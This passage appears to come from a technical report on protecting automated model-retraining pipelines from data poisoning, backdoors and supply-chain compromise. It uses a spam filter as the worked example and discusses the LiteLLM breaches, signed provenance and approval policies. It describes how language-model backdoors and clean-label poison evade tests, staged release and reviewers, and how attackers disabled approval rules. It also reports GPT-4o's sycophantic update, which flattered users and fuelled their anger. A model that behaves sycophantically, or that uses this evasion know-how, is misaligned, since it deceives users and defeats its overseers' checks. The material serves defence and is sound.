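Some models that seemed to resist the attack may have learned nothing useful. The decision tree had 94.2% accuracy and 0.888 precision both with clean labels and with 40% of them flipped, and a model that always chose the more common class would get the same scores. Comparing the tree with its previous version would have shown no change, so a release gate should also check that a candidate does better than always choosing that class.

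### What each limit costs

Keeping training data longer slows a shift in an average, because each night's data make up less of the total. If the message company kept messages for 90 days instead of 30, one night would supply 1.1% of the training set instead of 3.3%. But a new kind of spam would also take three times as long to reach its full share of the data. Keeping data longer can also help someone plant a backdoor. An attacker who adds five messages a night never has more than 150 in a 30-day training set but can reach 450 in a 90-day set, well above the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues.

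The company could also cap the change in each cycle, for example by rejecting any version that changes more than 0.1% of the previous version's decisions on the reference messages. The total change could then reach at most 3% in 30 nights, but the filter would need at least 20 nights to adapt to a real scam that affects 2% of messages. The same cap gives less protection in a faster pipeline. A model that gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's can, goes through 144 versions in 30 days, which would allow a change of 14.4%. A second cap on the total change from the original version would prevent this. Natural drift would eventually use up that allowance too, and the filter would stop adapting until someone approved a new reference version.

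Another option is to include trusted data in every training set, which would pull the model back as honest users' data do. In the running-average case, if an attacker supplies 5% of the outside data and trusted data make up half of the training set, the attacker's share falls to 2.5% and the largest average shift falls from 0.053 radii to 0.026. The message company has far less trusted data than that. Its 4,000 checked messages equal 0.13% of the 3 million in a full training set, so each would have to count about 83 times for them to carry 10% of the weight together. The filter might then memorize them, and it would keep treating old spam as typical. The company would also need a separate test set, because a filter trained on the checked messages would probably do well on them even if it had got worse elsewhere.

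The company can remove accumulated changes by periodically returning to a trusted version of the filter and retraining it on checked data. With a restart every week, a loss of 0.5% a night could add up to only about 3.4%. But retraining on the same 30 days of unchecked messages would put the poison back. If the company uses only checked messages, the filter loses whatever it learned from the others, including what it learned about that week's new scams, and the attacker can start again the next night.

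For the message company, a fixed reference with a cap on total change is probably the best place to start. If the reviewers spent a quarter of their time on the reference, they could replace all 4,000 messages every 40 days, and the filter could keep adapting in between.

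## Securing the accounts, software and files the pipeline uses

Account limits, caps on change and fixed references are designed for attackers who can only send data to the pipeline. An intruder who takes over one of the pipeline's machine accounts may be able to change these protections. For example, the message company's 4,000 checked messages are useful only while nobody else can edit their labels.

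### Tampering without crafting poison

An intruder who can write to the message filter's stored data can relabel any of the 3 million messages in the training set, including messages between honest users, so the limit on messages per account doesn't help. An intruder who can edit the training code could add one line that drops every spam report against a chosen sender just before training. This is harder to notice because the stored messages and labels would still look right.

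Changing a setting takes even less work. An intruder who raises the release gate's limit from 0.5 percentage points to 50 has in effect removed the gate. Someone who can write to the test records can enter a passing score. Someone who can write to the registry can leave the company's training alone, train a copy of the filter with a backdoor elsewhere, and use it to replace the version that passed the test. The company's reviewers read messages, so they could notice at most a few of the false labels.

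### Why unattended jobs are exposed

The company has to store a nightly job's keys where the job can read them, and any other program running in the same job can usually read them too.

Much of the other code a pipeline runs comes from strangers. Most training code is written in Python and installs packages from PyPI, a public registry. If a job installs the newest version of each package, it may run code that someone published an hour earlier, and that code would have access to the pipeline's keys.

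Model files can contain code as well. PyTorch, a widely used training library, traditionally saves models in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Just loading a downloaded model can therefore run an attacker's program.

Attackers can also get in through the programs that schedule training jobs. Ray, which spreads jobs over many machines, was designed for private networks, and its job interface accepted commands without a password. In 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had found Ray clusters open to the internet and were using them to mine cryptocurrency. Anyone who can submit jobs to a training cluster may also be able to change the data and models the cluster has access to.

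Head Topics' Korean article *LiteLLM 해킹 사고* (2026) describes two earlier attacks on training software. In December 2022, some development versions of PyTorch installed a malicious package that had the same name as a real one and tried to steal information. In December 2024, attackers broke into the release process of Ultralytics, a package for recognizing objects in images, and used it to distribute cryptocurrency-mining software.

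### March 2026: from a security scanner to a training-data supplier

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' AI models. A pipeline might use it to send messages to a labelling model. It is an attractive target because it handles the keys to those services, and ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that it has more than 95 million downloads a month.

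The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used the machine account aqua-bot to publish a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy as a safety check.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, gives three causes. The build system hadn't pinned Trivy to one known version, so it ran the malicious one. The scan shared an environment with the other build steps. LiteLLM also kept its publishing keys in that environment, where the scanner could read them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the attackers used a token exposed through Trivy. Pinning Trivy to a checked copy would have prevented the malicious version from running, and if the scan had run in its own environment, it couldn't have read the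 keys.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process, and soon afterwards they uploaded a second. The public source code stayed clean. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the package passed the installer's hash check because the attackers had published it with genuine credentials. The check confirms only that the files match those the publisher listed.

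LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. lilMONSTER, a consultancy's blog that summarizes PyPI's report, gives two hours and 32 minutes. If the packages were live for 40 minutes, a job that installed the newest version once a day at a random time would have had a 2.8% chance of running in that window, and one that ran every five hours would have had a 13% chance. With the longer window, the chances are 11% and 51%. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs) were safe because the image pinned its packages.

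One victim of the LiteLLM attack was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, though it was unclear how the group had obtained it.

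A breach of Mercor exposed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, according to court filings and hackers' claims cited in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach may also have exposed how Mercor's customers select and label their data. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began an investigation.

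These reports describe stolen data but don't mention any changes to training data, either at Mercor or at its customers. Someone could still have altered it, because the malware collected database passwords, which often allow a program to change data as well as read it. A customer could check older data by comparing it with backups from before 24 March. Even if nobody changed anything, stolen labelling instructions could help an attacker design poisoned examples that pass a laboratory's checks.

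### October 2026: a release through the front door

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases went through a private repository, container images carried signatures, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. In October, an attacker still published malware through that process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account, which corrects its earlier explanations.

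On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which AI agents write code and propose changes. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Revoking it would have blocked this attack at the start. Setting the key to expire after, say, 30 days would also have blocked it, because the attacker didn't use the key until 10 October, 136 days later.

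Inside the platform, the attacker found a GitHub token. The agents needed to propose code changes, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full control over every repository. It also bypassed GitHub's two-factor checks for sensitive actions. If the platform had used a machine account that could only propose changes, the attacker would have needed someone else to accept any change.

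The attacker used the owner's token to add automated jobs to internal repositories and copy out their stored secrets, which included two engineers' personal tokens. Keeping personal tokens out of the build system would have prevented the attacker from gaining access to those engineers' accounts this way.

The attacker then tried to make the release program fetch its code from a lookalike repository. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) lists the fake as Berri-AI/litellm, one hyphen different from the real BerriAI/litellm. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off. A rule that no single owner could disable would have stopped the attack at this step.

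A release normally needed an engineer to start it and the account on the office laptop to approve it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish, so that it could release fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Keeping the laptop rule would have made this harder, but Wang points out that an attacker with owner access could have removed it.

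The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October, and the container images stayed up until 14:20. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security firm Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could run. As of 26 October, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach. No one has reported altered training data in this case either.

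### Credentials and separate accounts

PyPI offers trusted publishing as an alternative to stored publishing keys. The publishing job proves which repository and workflow it is running from, and PyPI gives it a short-lived credential. The communications company Telnyx, whose package TeamPCP attacked days after LiteLLM's, later switched to this method, according to Akamai. Trusted publishing would probably have prevented the March upload, because the scanner would have found no lasting PyPI key to steal. LiteLLM was using it by October, but the attacker ran the trusted workflow itself.

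Short-lived credentials must also have narrow permissions. Broad GitHub tokens are a known danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes how, in August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen through a build tool called Nx to make companies' private code public. The main drawback of short-lived credentials is that the nightly run fails if the service that issues them is down.

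The message company could give each stage its own machine account.

| Machine account | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Add new messages | Change or delete stored messages |
| Labeller | Add labels to new messages | Change messages or existing labels |
| Trainer | Read the training data and save a candidate | Change the data, the reference messages or the test results |
| Tester | Read candidates and reference messages, record scores | Save or change a model |
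| Releaser | Switch users to a version with a passing score | Change models, scores or the release rule |

An intruder with the trainer's key could still save a backdoored filter that would probably pass the accuracy test, but couldn't falsify the score or change the rule. An intruder with the releaser's key could only choose among versions that had already passed. That could still cause harm, for example if the intruder brought back an old filter that misses current scams.

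This separation fails if one program can read all the keys, as LiteLLM's scanner could in March, or if one administrator can grant every permission, as in October. The company should keep the administrator's login out of automated jobs and require a second person to approve changes to permissions. Urgent repairs will then take longer, and a team that wants to publish quickly can easily relax such a rule, as happened at LiteLLM.

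### Packages, jobs and model files

Pinning means installing a chosen version of a package instead of the newest one. The safest form also pins the hash, because someone can later point a version label to different code. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, so pinning a tag would have given little protection. In October, LiteLLM's container tags "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to the malicious image for more than two hours.

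PyPI announced in July 2026, as quoted by Willison, that it now rejects new files for package versions more than 14 days old. This prevents an attacker with a stolen key from adding a malicious file to an old, trusted version. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

Pinned packages still need updates, but the pipeline can wait to accept a new version until it has been public for some time. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that a seven-day wait would have kept out both malicious March versions, and it would also have kept out the October one. Attacks on packages are frequent enough to justify some delay. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on a separate attack in May 2026 reports malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including a package from the AI company Mistral.

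A waiting period works only if someone else discovers the problem before it ends. People noticed the LiteLLM malware within hours, but a package that changed a few labels during training would be much harder to spot and might well go unnoticed for more than a week. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

Isolation limits the damage if a malicious package gets in anyway. The March malware tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, by starting a highly privileged program on every machine in a cluster. A training job should not have permission to start such programs. The message company could install packages in one step with internet access but no keys or messages, then train in a second step with the messages but no internet access. Malware in the second step could read the messages but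 couldn't easily send them out.

Isolation is less effective against tampering, because the training job must still produce a model. A malicious package inside the job could change labels in memory or alter the finished parameters. Isolation would also require the company to keep local copies of anything the job normally downloads, such as pretrained models.

Loading a pickle file can run code contained in it. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The company should convert a downloaded pickle file to safetensors on an isolated machine, since the conversion may require loading the file. Some models also come with separate code, which needs the same checks as any other package. A model in safetensors format can still have a backdoor, since backdoors are stored in the model's numbers.

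### What a chain of signatures proves

A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. If the tester signs a record containing the model's hash, the releaser can refuse any model with a different hash. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends this idea to every step from preparing the data to deploying the model.

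In their framework, a program computes the hash of every file that enters or leaves a step and produces a signed record:

record = signature over (hashes of inputs, hash of output, details of the code and settings, hashes of the input records)

In the message filter, the labeller would check the hash of the night's messages, add labels and sign a record of its work. The trainer would check the labelled messages against that record before using them. It would then sign its own record for the new model, which would include the hash of the labeller's record. The tester would do the same with the trainer's record. If someone later replaced an early record, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next record.

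Atlas stores the records in a log that accepts new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable. It runs each step in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that prevents the machine's operator from interfering and produces evidence of which software is running. Before using a file, a program checks that the expected party signed the file's record and that the file's hash matches the one in the record. It then checks whether the recorded step ran as expected, and follows the records back as far as the company's policy requires.

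Checking the recorded hashes and settings would catch several of the attacks described earlier. If an intruder changed one stored label after the labeller had finished, the hash would no longer match and the trainer could refuse the data. The hash of a swapped model wouldn't match either. If an intruder changed the release limit from 0.5 to 50, the recorded setting wouldn't match the approved one. The records can also help the company find affected models after an attack.

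Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and tested it while fine-tuning two language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. It added less than 8% to training time. Storing the results of earlier checks and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. These measurements are preliminary, and results may differ for larger training runs. They also argue for the system's security but report no attempt to break it, and they acknowledge that protection is still incomplete for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models.

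Atlas assumes that its operators manage their keys and access rules properly, and LiteLLM's October release shows what can happen when operators don't. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed the malicious version. It replaced its signing key two days later and by mid-November had stopped using a stored key for signing. This leaves attackers no stored signing key to steal, but the October attacker didn't need to steal one because the pipeline signed the malicious version.

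Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records listed the lookalike repository as its source. A user's program that accepted only code from BerriAI/litellm would have rejected the image despite its signature. Provenance records therefore help only if a program checks them against a rule that the attacker can't change.

Even a perfect chain of records can't show that the original data is harmless. Atlas compares files with known good hashes, which works for approved code or a checked pretrained model. But nobody has checked the 100,000 messages that arrive tonight, so they have no known good hash, and the first record can only show what arrived. Similarly, a signature from a supplier such as Mercor could prove that a data set came from the company and hadn't changed since signing, but an intruder might have altered the data before it was signed.

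In a clean-label attack on the message filter, the planted messages arrive through the normal route with correct labels, and the approved code trains the filter on them. The filter may then contain a backdoor even though every hash matches and every signature is valid.

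## Deciding which updates a person must approve

A model with valid hashes and signatures can still be harmful, and the release gate is the last chance to detect this before customers depend on it. The message company could add more automatic tests to its gate, have people approve updates, or both. Its reviewers can read only 400 messages a day, so it has to decide which updates need their approval.

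### What automatic tests miss

The message filter's half-point limit on lost accuracy can miss an attack on a small group of messages. Suppose an attacker wants to get emails impersonating one bank past the filter, and 40 of the 20,000 held-out messages are emails of this kind. If the current version gets all 40 right and the candidate gets all 40 wrong, accuracy falls by 0.2 points and the company releases the candidate. Two such attacks could succeed on the same night, because together they would lower accuracy by only 0.4 points.

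Scoring groups of messages separately can catch this, but only if someone thought of the right group beforehand. If the company scores the 800 messages about banking as a group, the 40 errors lower that group's accuracy by 5 points. If it groups messages only by language, and 16,000 are in English, the same errors lower accuracy for English by only 0.25 points and the candidate passes.

Adding groups also adds false alarms. Suppose the company divides the 20,000 messages into 200 groups of 100, and the filter normally gets 2% of them wrong. An alarm set at six errors in a group would produce about three false alarms a night. An alarm set at ten would produce about one in five months, but an attacker could add seven errors to a typical group without triggering it.

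Attackers have targeted single groups in practice. NIST describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Attackers used a virus-sharing platform to submit slightly different samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify that family. A separate score for each family might have exposed the problem, as long as the test files were labeled correctly.

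In the malware experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, AUC stayed stable even though recall fell, so a gate should also test each candidate model at the decision threshold it will use.

A backdoor with an unknown trigger leaves all these scores unchanged, because no test message contains the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a computer that tests 10,000 a second would need over three years to try them all. Close guesses don't help much either, since the backdoored models that Souly and colleagues tested generally behaved normally when given phrases that closely resembled their triggers.

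Some tools search for a trigger mathematically or inspect the model's internal values. NIST notes that most were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, and that one approach requires training thousands of extra models for comparison. It also cites research showing that, without an assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data. For example, in the message filter, a phrase that appears only in legitimate messages could be an attacker's trigger or a company's slogan.

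### The odds of finding poison by reading

People could look for poison in the data instead. If they read messages at random, their chance of finding at least one poisoned message is

chance = 1 − (1 − s × r)^n

where s is the poisoned share of the data, r is the chance that a reader recognizes a poisoned message, and n is the number of messages they read.

Suppose again that an attacker plants 100 messages among each night's 100,000. If the reviewers recognize every poisoned message they see, their chance of finding at least one rises from 33% on the first night to 87% within five nights. They may recognize far fewer, since the annotators in the study that Han and colleagues cite recognized less than 14% of clean-label poison.

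The same calculation works for the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues hid in their largest training set. That set would contain about 155 million documents if each were as long as the average poisoned one.

| What people read | Chance if they recognize all poison | Chance if they recognize 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 messages in one night | 33% | 5% |
| 2,000 messages over five nights | 87% | 24% |
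| 10,000 of the 155 million documents | 1.6% | 0.2% |

People would have to read about 1.85 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. At five minutes each, that is about 86 years of full-time work.

A patient attacker can make reviewing messages just as futile for the message company. If the attacker plants only five messages a night, the reviewers must read about 60,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which takes 150 days. By then, the first planted messages would have been out of the training data for four months.

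### Where a reviewer's time is best spent

Reviewers do better if they read the messages most likely to cause harm. Suppose 2,000 of the night's messages come from accounts less than a month old, and the attacker's 100 are among them. Reading 400 of the 2,000 would turn up 20 poisoned messages on average, and almost certainly at least one. An attacker who knows the rule will use older accounts, so reviewers should still pick some messages at random. If they pick 100 of the 400 at random from the whole night's messages, they have about a 10% chance each night of seeing at least one of the attacker's messages, whichever accounts sent them.

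Reviewers can also read the test messages that the candidate and the current version classify differently. Suppose there are 200 of these, including the 40 fake bank emails. A reviewer who reads all 200 will probably become suspicious on seeing so many similar emails from a supposed bank. A random sample of 400 test messages would contain fewer than one of these emails on average. This method finds affected groups of messages that nobody thought to score separately, but it won't reveal a backdoor.

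New sources are worth having a person review before the pipeline first uses them, because one decision can admit thousands of records. Changes to code and settings warrant even more attention, because a reviewer can read every line of a ten-line change but could never read 3 million messages. Sudden shifts, such as one network sending ten times its usual number of messages, are also worth having a person check, although many will have innocent causes.

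The company should also be more willing to wait for approval when an error would have worse consequences. If the filter moves spam to a folder, a customer can still find a wrongly blocked message there. The same error can do serious harm if the filter deletes spam, or if a hospital uses it for messages from patients.

### GPT-4o: good scores and a few doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had passed automatic tests and human review, but it made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

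According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

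The update did well on the offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions to assess areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

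Experienced staff also talked with the model before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because the test results were good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

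The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' ratings to the training rewards, so the model was likely to score well on a test that measured ratings and preferences. The staff's impressions were vaguer but depended less on what the training had rewarded.

OpenAI now treats behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It hasn't published the test scores or the number of staff who had doubts. We don't know how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If that happens with half of its updates, the new policy will cause many unnecessary delays.

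An attacker who steers a model through ratings could produce the same mix of good scores and uneasy testers seen with GPT-4o, which nobody attacked. The message company should therefore decide in advance what a reviewer with doubts can do. It could let any reviewer hold a candidate for one night while the current version stays in service. The reviewer would use that time to turn the doubt into a specific test, such as a set of messages from the sender that seemed wrong. The company would go one night without adapting to new spam.

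### The case against approving every update

If a person has to approve every version of the message filter and takes a day each time, customers are exposed to each new scam for a day longer. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, an approver who sleeps eight hours would delay at least one version every night. Volume is a bigger problem for the busiest pipelines. Spending 20 minutes on each of 100 updates a day would take over 33 hours, which is full-time work for more than four people.

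Approval can also become routine. If one candidate in 1,000 is harmful, a person who reviews one every night will see a harmful one about every three years. It is hard to stay alert for that long, especially when the test report shows no problems.

Work can grow faster than the number of people reviewing it, as happened at one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main code. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, about 90% of them labelled as AI-written, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

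The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half got a person's approval with no comment. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra work by approving more of it without comment, though some may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

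The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. Engineers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. This supports the argument that less human review can be acceptable. But these measures cover only the period soon after a change. They can also miss security flaws, and an attacker would design a flaw to avoid causing visible trouble. He et al. also studied only one company, which put no limit on spending for AI tools.

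*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller effect in a wider study of public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. Contributors the study calls "fleet operators" had a review rate below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were writing code, so part of the difference comes from who these contributors are.

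Studies also differ on how much work each AI-written change requires. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to approval and merging.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% of surveyed developers used AI to choose which changes deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume. Using AI to sort changes also creates a security risk, because an attacker could learn to write changes that the model rates as unimportant.

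### An approval table for the message filter

The message company can avoid much of the delay and routine approval by reviewing only the riskier updates. The table shows one way to do this, with assumed frequencies and times. Every candidate must pass the automatic tests before anyone reviews it.

| Change | Times in 30 days | Who must approve | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly retraining with no alarm | 25 | Nobody | None |
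| Nightly retraining with an alarm, such as a sharp rise in one group's errors | 5 | One reviewer, for two hours | 10 hours |
| Ordinary change to code, a package or a training setting | 6 | One engineer who didn't write it, for an hour | 6 hours |
| New data source or labelling method | 1 | Two people, for four hours each | 8 hours |
| Change to the release rule, the reference messages or permissions | 1 | Two people who didn't propose it, for an hour each | 2 hours |
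| New use with higher stakes, such as deleting spam | Rare | Two people, after tests designed for that use | Several days |

Apart from the rare new uses, this takes 26 hours a month. Having two people spend an hour each on every nightly version would take 60 hours, without anyone looking at the code. An attacker who avoids the alarms can get a poisoned version released among the 25 that nobody approves. But a person who looked at the same good scores would probably approve it too, so the company gives up little security by skipping that approval.

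An attacker could exploit the alarms by setting one off every night with a burst of odd messages, until the company stops updating the filter or the reviewers start approving flagged updates without checking them. If the same source causes an alarm three nights in a row, the company could exclude that source and train on the rest, though it would lose any genuine messages from it.

**Two-person approval.** If two reviewers each miss half of the harmful changes, only a quarter will get past both when they work independently, but half still will if the second reviewer simply trusts the first. The company should therefore hide the first reviewer's decision from the second until the second has recorded theirs. The approvals must also come from separately protected accounts, because the attacker in LiteLLM's October breach used stolen tokens to supply both.

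The company can check whether approval has become routine by occasionally submitting a change it knows is bad. If reviewers approve eight out of ten such changes, their approvals provide little protection. These tests take up reviewers' time, and the company must make sure that no planted change can reach the live filter.

**Independent test sets.** In the attack on a rival's newsletters, the false reports also mislabel the held-out copies, so a candidate that blocks the newsletters gets a higher accuracy score. To find the damage, the company needs labels from someone other than its users. The 4,000 checked reference messages provide these, but they would include only about eight examples from a group that makes up 0.2% of messages. The company could add 50 checked messages from each of its 20 most important senders, which would take the reviewers two and a half days, but attackers could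 still target other senders.

Independent tests also need protection from repeated use. If engineers keep adjusting the filter until it does well on the same 1,000 messages, the score will gradually become a worse measure of how well the filter works on other messages.

### What official guidance and the law require

Current guidance recommends checks on new data but mostly doesn't specify whether a person must do them. For targeted poisoning, NIST suggests controlling access to the training data, cleaning and checking it, and keeping records of its origin and integrity. NIST also calls for more research on backdoors and warns that defence is especially difficult if an attacker controls the training code or settings. Its report classifies attacks and defences but doesn't set rules for approving a release.

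In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on protecting the data that AI systems use. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends the advice to defence firms, federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others.

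The guidance itself, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), comes closer to a rule for automated retraining. It says verification and validation are necessary whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, which for the message filter means every night, and it recommends cleaning the data before every training run. If the database fails its certificate check, the organization should stop the run and audit the whole database for changes. A program could carry out most of these steps.

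The NSA recommends that whoever changes the data sign the new version, but this works poorly for automated pipelines. In the message filter, a program adds 100,000 labels a night, so a machine account would have to sign. The signature would identify the program but wouldn't show that a person had reviewed the labels.

The guidance also says that gradual changes in a model are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. A slow attack on the filter's catch rate would look like drift under this rule. The guidance is more cautious about human review of collected web data, noting that subtle edits can look valid to people and still affect what a model learns.

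*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee any system the Act classifies as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants, while it is in use. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these people must be able to detect and deal with anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. The *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* quotes the rest of the list, which requires that they can override the system's output or stop the system safely.

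Article 14 therefore concerns oversight of a system in use, and these provisions don't require a person to approve each retrained version. A company could meet them with people who watch the system's decisions and can stop it, even if a program releases new versions. The requirement to be aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. Even if the reviewers in He and colleagues' study had known about this bias, they would still have had twice as many pull requests to review.

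The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An automated pipeline could use that figure as the minimum for every new version.

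Article 15 doesn't specify which tests are enough, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. A company can't yet assume that passing a half-point accuracy test, or even a much better one, would satisfy the law.

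The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary spam filter is probably not high-risk, but if the message company adapted its filter to sort job applications, the company would probably have to comply from 2 December 2027.

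## Monitoring released models and recovering from poisoning

A version of the message filter can pass every test and approval and still contain a backdoor. The company therefore has to monitor each version after release and decide in advance how it would undo a bad one.

### What to watch

Running the same test messages through every version is a good start, because any change in the answers must come from the model. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends comparing versions on consistent test data before release and looking for new weaknesses in specific areas. Repeating the test every hour on the live filter would also expose a model file that someone swapped after approval, if the two models answer differently. Other monitoring signals come from real traffic.

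| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test messages | A swapped model; a slow decline since an early version | Attacks that the test messages don't cover |
| Error rate by group | Harm to one language, sender or type of mail | Groups nobody defined; errors nobody has labelled yet |
| Disagreement with an older version | Changed decisions on live messages, without needing labels | Poison that both versions learned |
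| Complaints | The exact messages that went wrong | Mail the filter blocked without the recipient's knowledge |
| Share of messages blocked | Large, sudden faults | Small, targeted attacks |

Suppose the filter normally blocks 40% of the 100,000 nightly messages, give or take one percentage point. An attacker who uses a trigger phrase to get 300 spam messages through lowers that share by only 0.3 points, so nobody would notice.

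Comparing the model with an older version works better here. A copy from 30 days ago shares no training messages with tonight's version, so a newly planted backdoor would be in only one of them. If the two normally disagree on 3,000 messages a night, the attack would raise that to 3,300. The total would still look ordinary, but a program that groups the disagreements by shared phrases would find 300 messages with the same odd wording. The comparison doubles the computing needed to run the filter. With a large language model, a company might compare only a sample of requests, and could then miss a trigger the attacker rarely uses.

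### Staged release

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. Suppose each new version goes to 1% of users for a day and handles about 1,000 messages. A fault that raises the error rate from 2% to 4% would cause about 20 extra errors, enough to notice if users report them. An attack on 0.2% of messages would affect only about two, too few to stand out.

A dormant backdoor passes a staged release because honest users never send the trigger. Extending the trial to a month wouldn't help, because the attacker can wait until everyone has the new version and can check for it by sending messages with the trigger to their own accounts.

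Staging also delays updates. With a one-day trial, most users get each version of the message filter a day late. If the pipeline produces a new version every five hours, about five versions would be on trial at once, each with its own group of users.

### When an alarm starts the wrong response

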